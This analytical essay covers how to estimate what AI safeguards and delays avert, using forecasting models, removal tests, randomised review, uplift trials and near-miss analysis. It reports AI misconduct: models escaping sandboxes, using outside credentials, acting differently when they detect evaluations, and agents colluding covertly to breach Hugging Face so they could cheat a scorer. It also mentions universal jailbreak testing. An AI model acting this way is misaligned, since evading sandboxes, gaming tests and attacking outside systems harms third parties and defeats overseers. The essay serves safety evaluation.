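Forecasters have already applied this kind of model to an AI safety intervention. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause but calls for developers to slow down enough to steer safely. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Amodei says that no incident prompted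 the delay, which he calls "very substantial".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which more computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then speeds up the research behind the next generation. An important early milestone is when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first predicted the date of this milestone from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They came to see "huge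 weaknesses" in that method, because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers and extrapolate that speedup.

The resulting dates are very sensitive to the trend. Suppose AI doubles engineers' speed today and full automation requires a twentyfold speed-up. The gain over unaided work has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Automation arrives in 17 months if the gain doubles every four months, and in 21 months if it doubles every five.

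A single assumption can matter even more. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at a larger scale. The second is knowing whether a better test score reflects something of real value, which is harder to measure and so probably harder to train. In the variant's baseline, the second kind improves slowly, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If the second kind improves as fast as the first, that AI arrives in June 2027.

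New evidence has also moved the AI Futures Project's dates. In August 2026, the member who expected the fastest progress gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this was likely to happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. An outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing had surprised them.

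A model whose dates can move by 20 months can still be useful for measuring an effect of two or three days, because the effect is the difference between two runs that share every assumption except the delay. If slower progress moves both runs from 2027 to 2029, the gap between them can stay small. We therefore have to test the assumptions that affect the gap, which may not be the ones that affect the dates.

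A cruder model is enough for this. Let $D$ be the length of the delay and $\ell$ the share of Anthropic's normal research progress that the company loses while it lasts. Anthropic then has to make up $D \times \ell$ days of work. If research has become $m$ times as fast by the time of the milestone, for reasons unrelated to the delay, such as a larger supply of chips, catching up takes less time:

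$$\text{postponement} = \frac{D \times \ell}{m}$$

With $D = 42$ days and $m = 1$, a postponement of two to three days puts $\ell$ between 5 and 7 per cent, so research continues at about 94 per cent of its normal pace. The table covers a range of values for $\ell$ and $m$.

| Progress lost during the six weeks | Postponement if $m = 1$ | Postponement if $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.5 days | 1.3 days |
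| 25% | 10.5 days | 5.3 days |
| 50% | 21 days | 10.5 days |
| 100% | 42 days | 21 days |

Doubling the length of the delay would double the answer, and doubling $m$ would halve it, but raising the loss from 6 to 50 per cent would multiply it by more than eight. The result depends most on the assumption that research hardly slows down while pretraining is delayed, and Lifland specifies that research and development continue during the delay.

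That seems broadly right. The new model would not have been ready to help anyone during those six weeks, and Anthropic's researchers still have their existing models. Chips meant for pretraining may also go to other experiments, which would make the loss smaller. But a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If that slowed its progress by a quarter for the six weeks, the postponement would be about ten days, and longer if the researchers never moved back. An evaluator would then have to decide whether to count the transfers as part of the delay or as a separate intervention.

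Waiting periods are a useful comparison because they act on research directly. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that such a wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A two-week wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and each late start delays the next model too.

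Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They say the delays are no longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures are close to Lifland's, but both sets come from the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement checks the arithmetic and not the assumptions.

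Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days describe different outcomes, so they don't conflict. Amodei is thinking of a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so releasing a model six weeks late could erase much of any lead Anthropic had. Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities first arrive anywhere in the world, and Anthropic's delay doesn't change that date if a rival would have reached them first anyway.

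Anthropic gave neither outcome as its reason for waiting. It wanted better security and better alignment, and the number of days postponed doesn't measure either. If the extra weeks stop someone from stealing the model's weights, the delay may have been well worthwhile even though it postponed almost nothing. To find out whether security improved, someone would have to try to break into Anthropic's systems as they stood in November and again as they stand in January.

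## Testing copies of an AI system with the safeguard removed

Economists had to simulate an America without the bank rescue because nobody could rerun October 2008. AI developers can often rerun events, because a trained model is a large file of numbers that can be copied. In a removal test, a developer removes one safeguard from a copy of the model and gives both versions the same tasks. For a single task, this comes very close to showing both $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, which is impossible for a bank or a patient.

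A removal test can also distinguish between explanations that fit an event-free record equally well. If the unprotected copy fails often and the protected one rarely does, the safeguard works on those tasks. If neither copy fails, the tasks didn't need the safeguard. If both fail equally often, the safeguard does nothing, and any event-free record in real use must have another cause, such as luck.

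### Designing a removal test

Filters are the easiest safeguards to remove, because the developer can switch them off without changing the model. Anthropic already offers something close to a pair of copies with and without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone can use it. Giving both the same hacking tasks would measure the effect of the extra safeguards. Comparing their customers' logs wouldn't isolate that effect, because organisations have to apply for Mythos and so differ from the general public.

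The evaluator should grade the answer the user finally receives. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, the user gets a reply from another model instead, the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Counting each block as a complete success would ignore whatever help the fallback model gives.

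Training is harder to remove because its effects are spread throughout the model's weights. The developer has to go back to a copy saved before the safety training and train it again without that part. Neutral material should replace the safety training so that both copies get the same amount of training. Two runs of the same recipe can produce somewhat different models, so it is worth training each version several times if the developer can afford it.

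Suppose a developer writes 200 dangerous requests and sends each one to both copies. Graders then decide whether each answer is harmful, without knowing which copy produced it.

| | Unprotected copy: harmful | Unprotected copy: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected copy: harmful** | 6 | 2 |
| **Protected copy: harmless** | 34 | 158 |

The unprotected copy gave 40 harmful answers (20 per cent) and the protected one gave 8 (4 per cent). For each request $i$, let $d_i$ be the protected copy's score minus the unprotected copy's, with 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The estimated effect is the average:

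$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{2 - 34}{200} = -0.16$$

The variance of the $d_i$ is about 0.155, which gives the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.155}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the safeguard cut harmful answers by between 10.5 and 21.5 percentage points.

That interval is valid only if the 200 requests are independent. Developers often write 20 scenarios and reword each one ten times, and a safeguard that handles one wording will probably handle the others. If the differences for two wordings of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error more than doubles and the interval widens to between 3 and 29 points. Running the same requests again only makes the result more precise for those 20 scenarios.

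The two requests that only the protected copy answered harmfully may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Running both copies on these requests more times would help test this. If the protected copy keeps doing worse on them, the safeguard is causing harm. For instance, a model trained to explain why a request is dangerous might reveal the dangerous information in its explanation.

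As with the capital and the guarantee in 2008, the result depends on which other safeguards are still in place.

Anthropic has tested some of its safeguards on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other tools. Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where reaching something outside would help with the task. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96 per cent. That figure is the best result, and a typical one could be much lower. These measures apply after training, so researchers can switch them on and off for the same model.

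### Adding one kind of training at a time

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic added training to older Claude models instead of removing a safeguard, and compared the effects of different kinds. After one model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

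Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. The comparison was sound, because the extra training did cause the higher score. But the score was no longer a good proxy for behaviour elsewhere, much as an exam mark is a poor measure when a student has practised on nearly identical questions. Someone who looked only at the target test could have recommended the wrong training.

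An evaluator therefore needs at least one outcome that the developer did not train on. The result for ethical advice is more persuasive than the result for direct training because advising someone else is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. However, it still comes from fictional dilemmas and older models.

### Why comparing two releases is not enough

Companies more often report how a new model compares with an old one. According to Pogorelec, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but so much changed between the two models that we can't attribute it to any one safeguard.

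The comparison spans two releases, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in between. The model also became more capable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. Greater ability could raise or lower the rate, since a stronger model is better at finding a way out of a sandbox but needs less outside help to finish the task. The surrounding filters changed too, and in early tests Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's.

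Opus 5.5, an earlier model from another line, scored 3.3 per cent on the same measure, so whatever lowered the rate was probably not unique to Mythos 5.2. To test whether a particular change, such as a new set of training examples, lowered the rate, Anthropic would have to rebuild Mythos 5.2 without it.

The result of such a test also depends on which outcome is measured. O'Rahilly and Kaviani find that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of the study's scenarios, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. A safeguard could lower one of these rates without changing the other.

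The release comparison does answer a customer's question about which model to use. It doesn't tell Anthropic which part of the training to keep.

### Randomising interventions while an agent works

Some safeguards act many times within one task, as when a reviewer checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Ordinary logs are a poor guide to whether this helps, because reviewers tend to pick actions that already look wrong. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) choose at random instead. This design compares individual decisions rather than groups of users, as introducing a safeguard in stages does.

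In one experiment, the agent is a customer-support assistant in a simulated shop. Each time it proposes to use a tool, such as one that cancels an order, there is a 50 per cent chance that a second AI model reviews the proposal first. The reviewer can approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. If there is no review, the action goes ahead.

Let $h$ be everything that has happened up to a decision and $\pi$ the rule for reviewing later ones. Here $Y$ is the final result, such as 1 if the customer's problem gets solved. The effect of a review at that point is:

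$$b(h; \pi) = E\left[\,Y(1;\pi) - Y(0;\pi) \mid h\,\right]$$

The rule $\pi$ matters because a later review might catch the same mistake. Suppose an agent processes the wrong refund in two stages, and a review at either stage would correct the mistake. With no later review, reviewing the first stage raises the chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent. If a coin flip decides whether the second stage gets a review, reviewing the first stage raises the chance only from 50 to 100 per cent.

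Sawarni and colleagues estimate both of these effects and a third, the gain from a policy such as reviewing every cancellation compared with never reviewing anything. In the refund example, reviewing both stages gains 100 points, but adding up the effect of each review on its own would give 200.

The first effect to estimate, with later reviews assigned at random, is essentially the average result after reviewed decisions minus the average after unreviewed ones. The other two need a statistical model, because few tasks in the data follow a given policy from start to finish. To check that model, the researchers ran nine review policies in the simulated shop, with 456 new attempts for each. The estimated gain was positive for all nine policies, both from the model and from the new attempts, and for eight the direct result fell inside the model's 95 per cent interval.

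A second experiment, on a simulated phone, shows why averages can mislead. Reviewing actions involving time and calculations raised the agent's score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Reviewing just one tool in that group, which turns dates into timestamps, raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A company with a limited budget might review that tool first. But the researchers examined 49 groups of actions, and even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero. They recommend confirming such findings in a new trial.

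The third experiment gave a coding agent problems that included some with contradictory tests. After each failed submission, the agent was randomly sent either a neutral note or a hostile message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The hostile message raised rule violations by 3.3 percentage points (0.6 to 6.1) after the first failure and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth, when one attempt was left. The effect was 5.7 points when at least 80 per cent of the tests passed and close to zero when fewer than half did. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a safeguard against such messages is most useful when an agent has nearly finished or is running out of attempts.

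All of these agents ran on fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest ones. The method should carry over more easily, because it requires only a record of what the agent did and control over the coin.

### Trials of people with and without AI

A filter on biology questions can avert harm only if the model would otherwise have helped someone cause it. To measure that help, researchers randomly give some people access to an AI model and compare their results with those of people using the ordinary internet. Two trials published in February 2026 give very different impressions of how much the models help.

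In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 with access to AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

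The models may still have helped, because the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would take over 300 people in each group. Intermediate results were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

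The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice could make, because answering questions about biology is only part of the work. Participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models date from mid-2025 and current ones are far stronger, so the result doesn't show that a model released today is safe.

The models in this trial also ran without their safety filters. That is the right choice for measuring the danger, but evaluating a filter requires a third group that uses the filtered model. Suppose 6 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, 12 per cent with the unfiltered model and 8 per cent with the filtered one. The model adds 6 percentage points of risk, and the filter removes 4. Without the internet-only group, a developer might claim that its filter removed a third of the risk, when it removed two-thirds of the risk the model added.

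Asking people what they could have done without AI is easier than testing it, but gives much weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on two exercises with Mythos 5.2, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the second 14 of 16 said so. They may be right, but none of them tried the task without the model. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a reason to doubt such answers. As it went on, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

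### When the model recognises the test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that, in 96 per cent of cases, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but Anthropic's own audits suggest that it often does. Investigators examined the model's internal workings and judged that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better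 or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because an evaluator can't work out which way to adjust the results from the share of affected transcripts alone.

A small example shows how large the error could be. Suppose safety training has no effect on real behaviour, and both copies misbehave in 20 per cent of tempting situations. But the training makes the model much better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 90 per cent of them instead of 10, and it never misbehaves when it does. The copies' failure rates in the test are then:

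$$\text{without training: } 0.9 \times 20\% = 18\%, \qquad \text{with training: } 0.1 \times 20\% = 2\%$$

The test shows a fall of 16 points, although the true effect is zero. If the training did work but both copies recognised 90 per cent of the tests, the measured fall would instead be too small, because few failures would be left for the training to prevent.

This could explain part of the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

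A model may also behave worse because it thinks a situation is artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI cybersecurity test, run with the usual safeguards disabled, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning, though good behaviour in an obvious test deserves less weight.

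Developers can use another removal test to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. They can run the same task in versions that look more and less like a test, or suppress the model's internal signs of recognition, and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods can miss cases, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The problem affects filters less than training, because a filter that only classifies text is unlikely to behave differently during a test.

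### From a failure rate to disasters averted

People study filters and look for gaps. A fixed list of 200 requests tests a filter only against attacks that its developer thought of. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore try to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

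The time it takes to break a safeguard is often more informative than the share of requests it blocks. A group can spend several hours finding a way past a filter, and once its method spreads, the filter may no longer have the effect measured in the test. Developers should therefore give skilled attackers equal time with the protected and unprotected copies, record the test date, and repeat the test when new methods appear.

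Suppose the filter in the worked example really does cut harmful answers from 20 to 4 per cent against real attackers. To turn that into disasters averted, the evaluator needs two more numbers, the number of serious attempts in a year, $N$, and the probability $c$ that someone who gets a harmful answer goes on to cause a disaster because of it:

$$\text{disasters averted per year} = N \times 0.16 \times c$$

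With 50 attempts a year and a $c$ of 1 in 1,000, the filter averts 0.008 disasters a year, or one every 125 years. With 500 attempts a year and a $c$ of 1 in 100, it averts 0.8 a year. The removal test supplies only the 0.16 used in both calculations. The relative reduction of 80 per cent may hold outside the test better than the 16-point reduction does, because developers usually fill their tests with unusually tempting or dangerous cases. Even so, the number of disasters averted remains unknown unless the risk without the filter is known.

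## Near misses and decoy systems as evidence of what was averted

A removal test measures how well a safeguard works, but not how often anyone needs it. Counting near misses, which are accidents that began and then stopped, can help evaluators estimate that frequency because near misses are usually much more common than disasters.

### Multiplying the barriers that were left

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979. Reactor meltdowns are too rare to count, so its analysts start from something that did go wrong at a plant. They list the barriers that still stood between that event and damage to the reactor core, and estimate the chance that all of them would have failed too. If the barriers fail independently, the estimate is a product:

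$$c = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that barrier $i$ fails, and $c$ is the probability that the event would have ended in disaster. The regulator calls an event a precursor if $c$ is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

*Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, by the risk analyst Gordon Woo (2017), describes a possible near miss. In January 2015 a winter storm cut both high-voltage lines to the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts. The reactor shut down automatically, but equipment problems and operator errors followed, and a valve that supplied cooling water failed to open.

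Take invented figures for a similar plant. Each of its two emergency diesel generators has a 2 per cent chance of not starting, a steam-driven cooling pump has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the crew has a 10 per cent chance of not restoring power in time:

$$c = 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.000002$$

With $c$ at 2 in a million, the storm barely counts as a precursor. If one generator had been disassembled for repair that day, $c$ would have been 1 in 10,000, fifty times as high, although nobody would have been hurt in either case.

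Adding up $c$ for every event and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated rate of disasters. Ten events, each with a $c$ of 1 in 10,000, over 500 reactor-years give an estimate of 2 meltdowns per million reactor-years. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take 1.5 million reactor-years without a meltdown.

This is the risk with all the safeguards in place. To find what one safeguard contributes, the evaluator sets its failure probability to 1 and recalculates. Without the steam-driven pump, $c$ for the storm rises from 2 to 40 in a million, so the pump averts 38 meltdowns per million such storms.

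The answer is only as accurate as the values of $q$. Nuclear plants test their generators regularly, so they have long records of starts and failures. AI developers have few such records. An evaluator who has to guess four probabilities should report a range for $c$, which may span several powers of ten.

### When one cause defeats several barriers

Multiplication also fails if the same thing can break two barriers. Suppose 10 per cent of generator failures come from a cause that stops both generators, such as contaminated fuel. The chance of losing both is then

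$$0.1 \times 0.02 + (0.9 \times 0.02)^2 \approx 0.0023$$

instead of 0.0004, and $c$ rises nearly sixfold to 12 in a million. A third generator running on the same fuel would hardly help, because the shared cause now accounts for 86 per cent of the double failures.

In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned more than 1,600 cables and disabled every emergency core-cooling system on one reactor. Operators kept the core under water with pumps that were not part of the emergency system. The reactor's cooling systems were meant to be independent, but their cables ran through the same space.

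### Woo's method: changing history slightly

The precursor method needs a list of barriers, and for many dangers no such list exists. Woo instead starts from a past event and asks what small change would have pushed it towards disaster, and how likely that change was.

In December 1994 Algerian hijackers seized a passenger jet and planned to destroy the Eiffel Tower with it. An informant told French intelligence about the plan, and commandos stormed the plane before it could fly on to Paris. Woo estimates at least a 10 per cent chance that the informant would have failed. He argues that airlines could have changed their rules on hijackings more than six years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but didn't, because the tower was unharmed.

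Woo doesn't explain where the 10 per cent comes from, and the chance that the tower would have been hit is lower. Even without the informant, the plane would have hit the tower only if the authorities had let it leave and the hijackers had steered it there. If each of those had an even chance, the probability of a hit drops to 2.5 per cent, which is still high enough to justify changing the rules.

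Assuming independence is a problem here too. Woo estimates that Western security services stop 26 per cent of terrorist plots by one person and 95 per cent of plots by ten. These figures are almost exactly what one would get if each member independently had a 26 per cent chance of exposing the plot. But members of a cell share training and habits, so one careful leader could protect all ten. Woo also relies on the number of plotters to estimate that the 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives had about an 8 per cent chance of success.

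The method is more convincing for the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Before 1995 it had last erupted in 1630, which suggests a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year. But it had also had three episodes of unrest in the previous century, which Woo treats as possible failed eruptions. Woo multiplies the frequency of these episodes by the chance that one leads to an eruption and gets about 1 per cent a year, which implies a chance of about one in three per episode. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

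Hindsight makes such cases look like stronger evidence than they are. Woo knew about the 2001 attacks when he picked the 1994 hijacking, and about the eruption when he picked Montserrat. A fair test would apply the method to every near miss from some period and count how many of the warnings came true.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI developers had a near miss of their own in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and their main aim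 seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

The agreement with OpenAI kept METR from assessing the safeguards, so most of what is known about them comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents left each other messages in Artifactory, a shared service for installing software |
| No internet access | Agents got out through flaws in Artifactory |
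| Alert on 27 June | On-call staff traced it to the test and let the run continue |
| Alert on 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory, closed that route and resumed testing on 7 July |
| The models' own restraint | Over 90 per cent of the agents already on the board joined in, although they realised the attack was out of scope |
| Hugging Face's defences | Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets before losing access on 13 July |

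The top two barriers failed through the same service, much as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry failed through the same cables. An engineer who gave each barrier a 1 per cent chance of failing and assumed the failures were independent might have put the chance of both failing at 1 in 10,000, when the shared service made it closer to 1 in 100. OpenAI has since concluded that its controls must be independent of one another.

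The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with public models or datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests.

Hugging Face deserves some credit because it detected the intrusion and locked out the remaining agents. But the attack had already lost most of its force. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an external process probably killed them. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so it is very unlikely that anyone there stopped them in response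 to it. Unless OpenAI can identify the process and show that it would work again, an evaluator should attribute the simultaneous stop to luck.

The agents' aim also limited the damage. They got as far as changing a private Hugging Face code repository and proposing that the company adopt the change, but the company never did. Agents trying to plant malicious code in software that thousands of people download would have had more reason to persist.

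An evaluator using Woo's method looks for changes that would have made an event worse, but here a small change could also have prevented it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They decided against simply submitting them because they believed a scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and if the agents had known that, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. An evaluator who considers only the worse versions of an event will overstate how close it came to disaster.

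OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the attack. It had left them off to measure the model's full ability. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate at which the model compromised infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these removal tests preliminary. The results are encouraging for the safety of the products, but they don't make the research environment safer if OpenAI keeps running models there without those safeguards.

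### Decoy servers and the PHP fixes

Sometimes an evaluator can watch what happens to a system that didn't get the safeguard. In October 2026, word leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit them began on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide as website owners then rushed to install the fixes.

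Security researchers run decoy servers, or honeypots, to see what attackers do. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports attempts from nine internet addresses over 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the fixes. OffSeq's decoys could only record these requests, so they show that people tried the attack but not whether it worked. One researcher ran decoys that really were vulnerable, and attackers had broken into them by 26 October. This is stronger evidence, but nobody had reported mass exploitation of real websites by then (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

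A vulnerable decoy comes close to showing $Y(0)$, the outcome without the fix, because it faces the same attackers in the same week as the repaired servers. Break-ins on the decoy rule out the explanation that there was no real danger. They don't show that the fixes kept everyone else safe, because there are several other possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the lack of reported successes is that the attack was difficult. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. Many servers also randomise where programs sit in memory, which makes such attacks harder, although *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks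 as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers had found a way round this by 23 October. Some possible targets, including Japanese banks, had also gone offline.

Servers without the fixes help distinguish between these explanations. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. OffSeq lists versions back to 5.4 as vulnerable but lists fixes only for 7.4 and later. If the fixes were the main reason for the lack of reported attacks, attackers should have broken into servers running the older versions in large numbers, but nobody had reported that by late October.

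ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* describes a similar case from July, when WordPress, a program for running websites, published a security fix. The first probe reached ELLIO's decoys the next morning, and mass exploitation followed within 48 hours of the fix.

The difficulty of the attack probably explains more of PHP's quiet first week than the fixes do. This isn't certain, because people who neglect their servers are also less likely to notice a break-in. The fixes may also have protected servers that never received them, since attackers have less reason to perfect an attack when most of the valuable targets are already protected. A quiet week doesn't mean the fixes were wasted, because attackers' tools were still improving.

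Pairs of decoy servers would give a better estimate. Suppose a researcher sets up 100 pairs with ordinary settings and repairs one server in each pair. If attackers break into 12 of the unrepaired servers and none of the repaired ones, the repair lowered the risk by 12 percentage points for servers like these. But the decoys have to resemble real servers. Attackers will break into a decoy too easily if its other defences are switched off, and skilled attackers may avoid an obvious decoy.

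AI developers can also use decoys, such as a fake password left where an agent might find it during a test, and count how often agents try it. Each attempt is a near miss that can't hurt anyone. Agents that recognise the trap will leave it alone, so a low count is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Proof of resilience or of fragility?

People can take the same near miss as evidence that a system is robust, because it survived, or weak, because it nearly failed. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

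Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that people tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one, although the manager's decisions were the same. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk. They knew the odds of damage, so the near misses should not have reassured them.

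Whether a near miss makes people more or less cautious can depend on how it is described. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss that looked like a disaster that didn't happen, and more after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. These were mostly hypothetical choices, so the size of the effect in a control room or an AI company is uncertain. But the wording of an incident report can sway readers even when the facts stay the same.

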